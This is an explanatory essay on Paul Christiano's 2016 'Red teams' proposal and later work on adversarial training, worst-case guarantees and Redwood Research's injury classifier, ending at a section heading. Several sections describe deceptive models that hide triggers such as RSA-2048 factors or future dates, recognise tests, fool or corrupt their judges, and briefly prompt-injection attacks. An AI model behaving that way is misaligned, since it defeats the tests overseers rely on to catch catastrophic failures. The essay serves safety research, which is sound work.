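# Paul Christiano's "Red teams" (2016): searching for catastrophic inputs during training

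## The 2016 post and the problem it set out to solve

"Red teams" is an essay by Paul Christiano on how to keep a machine learning system from ever failing disastrously. He published it on the blog ai-alignment.com on 28 May 2016. Developers train a machine learning system by showing it many examples and adjusting it until it performs well on them, but it can still do something terrible in a situation that none of the examples resembled. Christiano proposed that a red team, the name soldiers and computer-security staff use for colleagues who play the enemy, search for inputs on which the system behaves catastrophically. Developers would add those inputs to the training, and the red team would search again, until it could find no more.

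Christiano was then a doctoral student. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* lists him in the Theory of Computing Group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Filan's (2021) podcast introduction, he received a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

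### Why waiting for errors is not enough

A month after the post, Christiano co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of accident risks. One of its five problems is distributional shift, where a system receives inputs very different from its training data. Its example is a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, become dangerous on a factory floor. Christiano and his co-authors worried most that the bad decisions might be silent and unpredictable.

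The usual remedy is to "wait and see", which means releasing the system, collecting its mistakes, and training on them. This works well for a spam filter, but it fails where a single mistake is intolerable. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary testing before release is of limited help, because a tester needs about three million random trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that failures occur in fewer than one situation in a million, and more if the world changes afterwards.

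Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most of learning theory ignores this difficulty. The usual theorems concern average performance, and the usual algorithms try more or less everything to see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting safely through each step looks excellent on average, but its chance of getting safely through 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

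They also studied an alternative that Christiano mentions, in which the system asks a human when it is unsure. In general, a system that does not keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the human mentor could have avoided one. But if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that ordinary algorithms can learn, then both the rate of questions and the system's extra risk compared with the mentor's fall towards zero over time. Asking for help is therefore an option when a human is available, though Christiano's model deals with the case where no human is.

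### The formal model

Christiano set out that model on the same day in a companion post, *Learning with catastrophes*, which he reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. An agent interacts with its environment over a series of episodes. Each episode yields a transcript, the record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The model also covers classifying a photograph, where the transcript is just one input and one label.

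During training there is also a judge (Christiano's word is "oracle"), who looks at a transcript and decides whether it is catastrophic. The judge might be a quality-assurance analyst. The judge will rule on any sequence of observations and actions, including one that never took place, so training against catastrophes can start before the agent has any contact with the real world. Once the agent is at work, it cannot consult the judge, because nobody has time to review each action before the agent takes it. The method fails if the real environment produces even one catastrophic transcript. Christiano therefore scores a method on the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He also allows a batch version, in which catastrophes count only at test time.

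A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. The plausibility condition stops an adversary from succeeding with nonsensical inputs. If a car's cameras show nothing but static and then a collision, the transcript is weak evidence of how the car drives.

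A human can judge the behavior of weak systems. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants its judge to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a good solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how to know enough about the way the system chose an action to evaluate that action. These requirements are demanding, and the rest of the scheme depends on meeting them.

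The model also assumes that at least one policy (a complete rule for what to do in every situation) never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. The goal is for the agent to earn as much reward as the best of the policies in some class that never make a catastrophic decision.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the repost that this assumption is "somewhat strong". Suppose the judge looks only at outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could. Then for any outcome the judge would condemn, some environment produces it no matter what the agent does, so no policy is safe. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's judge sees actions as well as observations, and that the two conditions already cover this case. Shah had read the conditions, but his point was that they change the goal. A judge who asks whether the agent's decision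 was bad, given what the agent could have known, screens for foreseeable catastrophes, so a method that relies on that judge cannot guarantee that no catastrophe will ever happen. Shah thought the post should have said that the judge must work this way, and rmoehn agreed.

I think Shah is right about the wording and that the narrower goal is still worth having.

It covers the failures that worry alignment researchers most. Shah also wondered whether developers need to aim at catastrophes at all if they can build a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it. Wei Dai answered that an agent could look corrigible throughout training and still turn out to be malign, and Shah accepted this. Christiano calls a failure malign when the system "applies its intelligence in the service of an unintended goal", and benign when the system is merely incompetent.

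### Cheap corrections and an expensive search

The problem has a simple solution if access to the judge is unlimited. Before each real episode, the trainer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, the trainer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, lower than any real episode can give, and starts again. Christiano notes that this loop must end if the agent is a competent learner. The number of corrections is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

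For example, suppose an agent must choose between two actions and starts with 1,024 candidate policies, at least one of them safe. On every input, the policies vote and the agent takes the majority's action. When the search finds an input on which that action is catastrophic, the agent discards every policy that voted for it. This removes at least half of the candidates, leaving at most 512, then at most 256 after the next catastrophe, and so on. A safe policy never votes for a catastrophic action, so it is never discarded. Ten corrections, if that many are needed, leave only one policy, which is safe. Learning theorists call this the Halving algorithm, and *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives the general limit on its mistakes, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates.

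Finding the ten inputs requires an exponential search, which Christiano calls the big problem with the algorithm. If an input is 100 bits long, about as much as a dozen characters of text, it has roughly 10^30 possible values. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all. The last search takes the longest because it has to cover every possible input to show that no catastrophe remains, whereas the earlier searches can stop when they find one.

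The easy half of the example also depends on taking a vote among the candidates, which a neural network does not do. A network proposes one candidate at a time, its current weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, analyse the same cycle of proposal, counterexample and update, and show how many rounds this can take. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 candidates, each of which outputs "yes" on exactly one input. The learner proposes the candidate that outputs "yes" on input 7. An adversary replies that the right answer on input 7 is "no", which rules out only that candidate. This can continue for 1,023 rounds, whereas a vote would need at most ten.

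The learner finishes much faster when the adversary is less hostile. If the adversary picks at random between the two inputs on which the proposal and the truth disagree, it reveals the answer half the time, and the learner finishes after a couple of rounds on average. Braverman and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite class of candidates, provided that the adversary would pick the same counterexample if the proposal and the truth were swapped. A red team has no reason to meet this condition, since it is looking for whatever makes the current system fail.

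Size is a further obstacle. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so even the Halving limit allows 16 billion corrections. Ordinary training also adjusts the weights slightly instead of ruling out every setting that fails on a given input, so a later adjustment may undo an earlier one. The argument that the loop must end therefore gives reason for hope with neural networks, but it doesn't prove that the loop will end.

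### The game between agent and adversary

Since nobody can search every environment, Christiano replaces the search with an opponent. The agent, A, plays a game against an adversary, B, which takes the part of the environment. B wins if the judge finds the transcript catastrophic, and A wins otherwise. Before each real episode they proceed as follows:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns, B supplying observations and A choosing actions, until they have produced a transcript.
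3. If the judge calls the transcript catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. Then return to step 1, so that a single win for B wipes out A's whole run of safe games.
4. If the transcript is not catastrophic, add it to B's training data with a reward of −1.
5. If the counter is still below N, a number the developers choose, raise it by one and return to step 2. Otherwise the real episode may begin.

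Christiano describes this as playing N games, though his steps produce N + 1. A gets no reward for a safe game. It learns to be useful from the real episodes and learns only what to avoid from the game. B improves with practice, so A faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that an adversary chose because the model fails on them. Researchers already used the technique against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In a comment on *Online learning 2: bandit learning with catastrophes*, a follow-up to his two posts, Christiano later conceded that the first version of "Red teams" may have given those researchers too little credit. He also defined a red team more neatly, as a group of humans, or a powerful and hopefully aligned AI, that acts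 as the adversary in training or development.

### Being "better than nature"

A run of safe games directly shows only that B could not win. To conclude that the real world will not cause a catastrophe either, one has to believe that B is at least as good as the world at exposing the agent's weak points. Christiano therefore wanted the red team to be "better than nature" at producing problem inputs. It has to find only the flaws that the agent would otherwise run into.

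B has some advantages over the real world in finding the agent's weaknesses. Finding them is its only task, it can try repeatedly before the agent does anything that matters, and it can invent situations that have never occurred. But the real world is large and strange, and it has many more episodes in which a flaw could appear.

The follow-up post, which describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, quantifies the benefit of a good red team. A learner has to pick one of several policies after a trial phase in which catastrophes are harmless because they are simulated or hypothetical. Each catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ, where τ is a small number representing how much risk the developers will accept. If the learner samples test situations as they naturally occur, the number of trials it needs grows with (b + 1/τ)², where b is the largest ordinary reward. Very rare catastrophes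 therefore make the trial phase impractically long.

If the learner also draws situations from a red team's guess about where the catastrophes lie, and the penalty is capped, the number of trials grows with (b + a(b + ε))² instead, which doesn't depend on the risk tolerance τ. Here ε is how far short of the best policy the learner may fall, and a is the largest factor by which the guess underrates any dangerous situation. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and τ equal to one in a million, the figure inside the outer brackets falls from about a million to 111, and the number of trials falls by a factor of about 80 million. A commenter suspected that a simpler algorithm would remove the square, which would make the reduction a factor of about 9,000.

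The difficulty lies in a, because the method still works if the red team underrates a dangerous situation a hundredfold, but not if it overlooks one altogether. The red team has to avoid such omissions for every policy under consideration. *Online learning 2: bandit learning with catastrophes* acknowledges that a guess that meets this requirement may be very difficult to find. It also notes that the whole calculation fails if the system can escape the simulation, since catastrophes in the trial phase would then be real.

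It is hard to tell how confident Christiano was in the method. In "Red teams" he called it the "most realistic long-term approach" and treated its feasibility as an empirical question, to be settled by theory, small experiments and experience with deployed systems. In *Learning with catastrophes*, which bears the same date, he wrote that the approach has serious problems and "I don't think it can work on its own", though he expected it to combine well with other techniques. The two statements are compatible, since the most realistic approach may still be inadequate alone, but each post read alone gives a different impression of his confidence. Ten years later, Patel (2026) reported in the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

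## Theory: why the search can miss failures, and ways to make it easier

The search fails if a model's bad behavior depends on something the red team cannot produce. "Red teams" gives the example of SHA-1, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of 160 bits. A collision is a pair of different files that produce the same string. Anyone can check a collision quickly, but nobody had published one when Christiano wrote the post. A model might behave well on every input except those that contain a collision. Even a red team that fully understood this rule could not have produced an input that triggers the bad behavior.

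Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files, in February 2017, after about nine quintillion hash computations. A red team can now add the two files to the training data. This deals with a model triggered by a SHA-1 collision, but not with one triggered by a collision in a newer and stronger hash function. The collision came nine months after the post, so a model trained in May 2016 could have passed every test and encountered its trigger within a year.

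Christiano used a longer-lived puzzle in his 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody has published. The model in the essay behaves badly when its input contains the two factors and well otherwise. It can check the factors just by multiplying them.

RSA-2048 was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The public record is RSA-896, a smaller number from the same challenge. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring it that September with Anthropic's model Claude. By the website's extrapolation, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the best known method for ordinary computers. Germany's cybersecurity agency is reviewing a claim that someone has cracked RSA-2048, but there is no public evidence of this,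 according to Paganini (2026) in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, points out that a deceptive model could equally well use any condition that is easier to recognize than to bring about. The date is a much simpler example. A tester can type a future date into a prompt but can't write the real news from that date. A model could also wait for an input that may not exist, such as a file whose hash is all zeros. An adversary may then be unable to prove even that some input would trigger the failure.

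### How many failures a search leaves behind

Failures that don't involve cryptography may be just as hard to find. In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018), Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A red team that searches for a year then reaches about the 24th failure, and searching a thousand times longer finds only about ten more. If a million copies of the model ran for a year and encountered failures at the same rate, they would reach about the 44th, including twenty the red team had never seen. The doubling is only an assumption, but it shows how a search can almost stop finding new failures while many remain.

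Christiano thought the problem might still be manageable because he wanted to eliminate only malign failures. He considered it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, since their effect is like that of human incompetence or a security hole. He thought malign failures were rarer and potentially avoidable. He admitted that the line between the two can blur. If a system searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction of what people want, a small error in the prediction makes a capable optimizer work against them. He hoped that aiming for corrigible systems would sharpen the distinction, but called this highly speculative.

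Amplification, Christiano's method of building a stronger judge from many calls to a weaker human or model, was meant to keep the judge more capable than the model it judges. He thought safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model more capable than its judge.

Rohin Shah found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every kind of failure. But he objected that it would be "very hard to knowably meet this standard", because developers would also need a strong argument that no failures remained. Christiano replied to Shah's doubts about other techniques, but not to this objection. For a system that must not fail even once, it is the more damaging one, because an outside observer cannot tell whether the search has found every failure or has only stopped finding new ones.

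### Making the adversary's job easier

Several of Christiano's remedies change the red team's task instead of making its search more thorough. One is to distort the model's observations. Every input passes through a filter before it reaches the model, and a second network, the recognizer, tries to distinguish real inputs from ones the red team made up. Developers train the filter until the recognizer can't tell them apart. For example, a filter that randomly altered a few digits of every long number would spoil any factorization of RSA-2048. It would also prevent the model from doing tasks that need exact digits, such as checking a digital signature. The recognizer must also be at least as good as the model at detecting fakes, or the model may still detect a difference that the recognizer missed.

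Developers could instead abstract the observations, replacing raw data with a summary that is easier to fake. A self-driving car's planning system might receive the line "pedestrian, 12 meters ahead, walking left" in place of a video. A red team can write thousands of such lines much more easily than it can produce convincing video. But the planner loses everything the summary leaves out, and the component that writes the summary can introduce errors, such as overlooking the pedestrian, that red teaming the planner won't fix.

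The adversary might also get access to the model's internal computation. If some internal signal switches on when the input contains the right factors, the adversary can switch it on directly, without factoring anything. But its changes have to be limited, because an adversary that can change anything can make any model fail by overwriting the step that chooses the action. It should be able to produce every internal state that a real situation could cause, and few others. Even a modest change could make a harmless model look dangerous, for instance by redirecting the part that predicts what a hostile opponent will do. A model's trigger could also be spread so thoroughly through the network that no small change would set it off.

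Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, could help the adversary decide where to look. Christiano's argument for this is that training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data, so a competent malign failure has to use parts that are already active during training, but under different conditions. Shah first thought this argument assumed that models cannot cope with new situations. Christiano replied that it assumes only that the model's intelligence comes from training on that data, and Shah accepted the point.

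But many rounds of training to fix the failures that interpretability reveals could leave only the failures that people can't understand. Christiano therefore advised developers who were at all unsure of their methods to treat a visible potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This advice is in tension with the 2016 procedure, in which each catastrophe becomes another training example.

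### Proof as a looser search

The goal of verification is to prove that no bad input exists. The most literal proof would be to check every possible input, which is as impractical as the exhaustive search in the 2016 model. Christiano observed that a much shorter proof may be available if the adversary cannot cause a failure even when it is allowed to do things that could not happen in the world.

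A small example shows how a verifier can reject a safe network. Suppose a network computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1, and any result above 0.5 would be catastrophic. The result is always zero, so the network is safe. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity ignores that both are the same x. This amounts to letting the adversary choose the two values separately, so it picks 1 and 0, gets a result of 1, and the verifier rejects the network. Looser rules make proofs shorter but false alarms more common. Developers can compensate by training the model to satisfy the requirement by a margin, if the requirement is easy to meet.

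Verification methods also need a property to prove, and nobody can write a mathematical definition of catastrophe. Christiano suggested using a learned model of the judge, which could be slow and reliable because developers would need it only during training. Shah thought this was possible in theory but would take a great deal of computation, since verification would query the judge far more often than training does. Christiano replied that the overhead might be small if the safety requirement is easy to meet and the task itself takes up nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the overhead was not a clear obstacle, but neither had an estimate of it for a realistic system.

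### Describing an input instead of producing it

*Worst-case guarantees* relaxes the adversary's task furthest, by letting it describe a situation (a "pseudo-input") instead of producing a concrete input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. The judge then has to work out what the model would do if it received such an input.

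Christiano requires that it remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. If the adversary may offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", it can use that description against any model, and no amount of training will make the model behave acceptably on it. If the adversary may offer only complete, concrete inputs, it again faces the factoring problem.

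Hubinger replaced the hard limit on descriptions with a probability. For each description, the judge estimates how likely an input in real use is to fit it, and how likely the model is to misbehave on an input that does. The model's penalty is the largest product of the two. An absurd description adds little to the penalty, because almost no input in real use will fit it. Suppose one input in ten million contains the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90 per cent of those. The penalty is then nine in a hundred million, but over a billion uses that means about 90 failures. Because the penalty counts only the worst description, it understates the danger from a model with many unrelated triggers, unless a single description covers them all.

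Amplification builds both the adversary and the judge from copies of the model, so the model helps oversee itself. If the model goes wrong, it may also corrupt its judge, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. He suggests checking the model with an older version that developers still trust. If that version finds a fault, it can search the saved checkpoints for the point where the fault appeared, and developers can retrain from just before it. They must notice the fault before the trusted version is too far behind the current model to recognize it. The judge must also give accurate probabilities for inputs that nobody can produce, and a deceptive model must be unable to fool it.

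### What a clean test record is worth

Hubinger also worked out how much reassurance testing gives without an adversary. Suppose the model has a fixed chance of behaving acceptably on each input, and that before testing, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After m acceptable trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is n/(m + n + 1). After a million tests without a failure, the risk is therefore about 1 per cent over 10,000 uses and about 50 per cent over a million. To be fairly safe, developers need far more tests than uses, but companies release popular software with far fewer. The guarantee improves considerably if it takes several failures to do real harm.

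A deceptive model that can't tell tests from real use might misbehave at random, since its one lapse could come after release. If it gains nothing when testers catch it, its best strategy gives it an n/(m + n) chance of misbehaving during n real uses after passing m tests. This is almost the same as the figure for accidental failures, so under these assumptions deliberate deception is no worse.

The calculation holds only if inputs in testing are like those in use. A million tests without a factorization of RSA-2048 give almost no evidence about how a model will behave on an input that contains one. If the model recognizes tests, the assumption fails for every kind of input, even without a cryptographic puzzle.

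### Setting catastrophes aside

By 2021 Christiano had decided to work on a different part of the problem first. His essay *Low-stakes alignment* considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so "wait and see" is good enough. He explained that he knew how to define the low-stakes problem but did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes.

Under the definition, over T decisions the system should lose at most an amount proportional to ρk√T compared with an aligned one. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. With a million decisions, each worth one unit and able to lose at most one, and with k equal to 1, the allowed loss is on the order of 1,000 units, or 0.1 per cent of the total. If one decision can destroy all million units, the same formula allows a loss of a billion, so it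 gives no guarantee against the catastrophic decisions Christiano was leaving out. He expected that a good objective for the low-stakes case would also help with the catastrophic one, especially if it captured the information the model has about its own treachery.

### Judging rare behavior from the mechanism

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process that generates inputs, and discusses how to estimate the probability that this process produces a catastrophe, even if it never has. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021. A deceptive model that recognizes tests almost perfectly should still occasionally fail to recognize one. Its probability of causing a catastrophe might be tiny, but still much higher than that of a harmless model, which has no reason to cause one. Developers could detect this difference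 with a rough estimate and then train the model to lower the probability. According to the paper, such estimates should supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs.

The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* gives a simple example of how this could work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Random sampling would need around 10^18 trials to find a case, but someone who understands the structure can estimate each condition's probability from a few million samples and multiply the three estimates. In a real network the structure may be too complicated for any person to follow, so the researchers want an algorithm that computes the estimate from a formal explanation of the network.

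Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. The tail-risk essay describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and then checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that examines one layer at a time can miss that the two answers are linked, treat them as separate coin flips, and estimate that they agree half the time. A similar error in the other direction would make a dangerous model look safe.

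Early tests on language models were disappointing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested ways to estimate how often a model produces a chosen word or word fragment when this is too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. Methods based on the network's internals did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favored them. Importance sampling is therefore close to what a red team does.

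The researchers then moved to simpler networks. Their working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a method that analyzes a network's structure can always estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling can with similar computing time. Such a method is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, sampling suggests that it always does, but structural analysis supports no conclusion about other inputs until it finds a reason for the pattern. This restriction matters when a model may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

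*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm that beats sampling for wide networks with random weights. It lists trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as key challenges, both of which will probably require access to the process that produced the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a plan in this way, inspecting them after training would not reveal it. The center's researchers therefore want to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

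The RSA-2048 example is still a problem for tail-risk estimation. The tail-risk essay acknowledges that a model could choose a puzzle it expects someone to solve, and that a red team that can't produce the solution would miss the danger. Estimating a probability instead of finding an input does not help by itself, because a red team that fills in the factors at random has less than one chance in 10^300 of getting them right. The researchers hope to base the estimate on everything the model learns in training, including any expectation that the solution will one day appear. But they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

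## Experiments: what happened when researchers searched for failures and trained on them

"Red teams" suggested two small experiments. One would withhold from a classifier's training the images it is most likely to confuse. In the other, a program would play PAC-MAN with a lethal ghost that was absent from its ordinary training data.

The post also acknowledged that researchers had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, and that this had not made their networks resistant. *Position* (2025), a critique of mathematical guarantees of robustness, describes a continuing cycle in which each defense stops one kind of attack and seldom any other. Adversarial training weakened attacks that alter an image in a single step, so attackers began to use several steps. Researchers countered the multi-step attacks with defensive distillation, which others then attacked too.

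*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, predicts the same cycle for AI agents that read untrusted text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text. AutoDojo rewrites the instructions until they get past the agent's defense. Developers could train a detector on the successful rewrites, but an attacker could then run AutoDojo again on the new detector. Since 2016, resistance has improved mainly against attacks that resemble the ones in the training data.

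### Finding rare failures faster

A red team has to find failures before anyone can train on them, and searches in simulation have worked well. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two agents at DeepMind. One had to keep a humanoid body standing, and the other had to drive a car around a track without hitting the walls. After 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester sees too few falls to learn what causes them.

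The researchers therefore studied earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They used records of those versions to train a predictor that estimates how likely the agent is to fall from any starting pose. Their adversary drew a batch of starting poses, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent fell. It needed a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Replaying the starting poses that had caused falls in training took about 10,000 episodes, so most of the gain came from learning what the old failures had in common. For the driver, the adversary needed a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

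The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for balance, since a pose that is awkward for a weak agent is also awkward for a strong one. It is much less reasonable for malign failures, because if a model misbehaves only once it is capable enough to benefit, its earlier versions will not show the failure. The adversary also drew its starting poses from the same distribution as ordinary testing, so it could pick out dangerous situations but could not invent new ones.

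Christiano co-authored a plan for a contest that gave the adversary far more freedom. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) asked defenders to build a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers could inspect the whole model and submit any picture, as long as every human judge agreed on what it showed. One confident mistake would break a defense, and the first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80 per cent of an ordinary test set. The organizers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, and expected some entrants to beat it with defenses that worked only against those attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model with a perfect score. The contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial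 Examples*, still describes the organizers as checking that entry and preparing the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's directory listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, and there is no sign that the 90-day test ever took place.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, came closer to carrying out the 2016 proposal. Christiano suggested the project and sat on Redwood's board, which he disclosed when he argued for the work in 2021. He argued, essentially as he had in 2016, that developers can safely correct an AI that attempts something terrible in a simulation, as long as the judge recognizes the attempt. He wanted AI companies to have whole departments searching for such behavior.

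The project used a harmless substitute for catastrophe. A language model continued a story, and a classifier had to catch every continuation in which someone got hurt. Christiano thought this was a surprisingly good analogy because the task is very easy, yet ordinary training still leaves rare failures. His target was 10 to 30 "nines" of reliability. Ten nines is 99.99999999 per cent, or one failure in ten billion, and thirty is one in 10^30.

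He also pointed out that the project differed deeply from the problem he cared about, because the classifier would make honest mistakes, whereas a treacherous model would fail deliberately after waiting for an opportunity. He guessed that this and related differences roughly halved the project's usefulness, which he considered acceptable for early work. He was also unsure whether developers should always train on the failures they find, because a model can learn to avoid those particular cases and little else.

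*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood set this up. The generator took three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. The classifier scored each proposal for the risk that it described an injury, and the generator produced new ones until one passed. Paid contractors judged which sentences described injuries, since no program could do this reliably. The catastrophe was the classifier passing a sentence that described an injury.

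A story can continue in many harmless ways, so the filter could be very strict. It rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of describing an injury. This removed 50 to 60 per cent of the proposed sentences, but human raters liked the rest about as much as unfiltered ones.

This caution accounted for most of the reliability. Before any adversarial training, Redwood estimated that 0.003 per cent of the filtered sentences contained an injury, compared with about 2.5 per cent without the filter. That is four nines of reliability, but about 300,000 times the failure rate that ten nines allows. Checking for ten nines would also have been impractical, because a tester needs about 30 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it. Redwood estimated that sampling and labeling 30,000 examples cost about $10,000, so 30 billion would cost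 about $10 billion.

Redwood then attacked the classifier in three rounds, each with a different adversary, and retrained it on the results:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand in a web page that displayed the classifier's score as they typed. They looked for injuries that scored below 5 per cent, and contributed 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successes. The team kept the versions that fooled the classifier and had people check them, which added 12,514 examples.
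- Contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This produced another 4,904 examples.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, while the examples that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too. This suggests that the repairs were not creating new weaknesses, which is encouraging for the 2016 loop. But adversarial training did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary inputs. On 100,033 ordinary story snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries.

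Doubling the search time is a modest gain for a system that must never fail. Another fourteen doublings would raise 26 minutes to about a year of continuous work, and the later ones could well be harder to achieve than the first. One reader of Redwood's announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. A member of the team replied that about 4,900 tool-assisted examples were few for a model of that size, and that larger models should learn more from each. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) offers some support for the claim about larger models. It found that larger language models were clearly more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training, but that size helped little when models were trained only on clean data.

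The announcement had also overstated the tool's benefit by comparing the $8 cost of finding a failure with the tool to the $10,000 cost of finding one by random sampling, a factor of about a thousand. Another reader objected that the fair comparison was with contractors who were trying to find failures without the tool. Redwood later made that comparison and concluded that the tool roughly doubled the contractors' speed. The average times show a speedup of 1.5 times for the original classifier and 1.7 times for the final one. The researchers believed that the tool helped more with blatant failures, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

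### What Redwood got wrong

Redwood later said its announcement had been too positive and added a notice to it. The team had "[fallen] well short" of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Ziegler, in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, called the results "a little bit disappointing". He also said that attacks by an adversary are a rough test for a deceptive model that waits for a clear sign that testing is over, while the failure rate on ordinary inputs matters for one that misbehaves at random.

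The paper reported that the remaining failures were less blatant, but this finding depended on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

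Redwood's first explanation is that contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had died earlier. The training data therefore contained few of the blatant failures that mattered most. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors use the same tricks repeatedly. More frequent updates might have blocked those tricks and forced contractors to find new ones.

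The classifier had not even learned properly from its training. With an ordinary cutoff of 50 per cent, it called more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless, though most contained injuries. Only the very strict cutoff hid this. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks and becoming more likely to flag text written that way. In that case it could have become harder to fool in the experiment without becoming any safer elsewhere. Recognizing the style of an attack is a simple relative of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

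Redwood thought better execution might have produced better results, so it did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The researchers also thought they had picked the wrong kind of catastrophe. A classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, so using a bigger model would have improved performance without revealing much about malign failures. They proposed tasks in which only a competent model can cause a catastrophe. One example is a generator that must avoid vivid descriptions of injury, since a model has to understand such descriptions to write them.

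### Whether repairs carry over to new attacks

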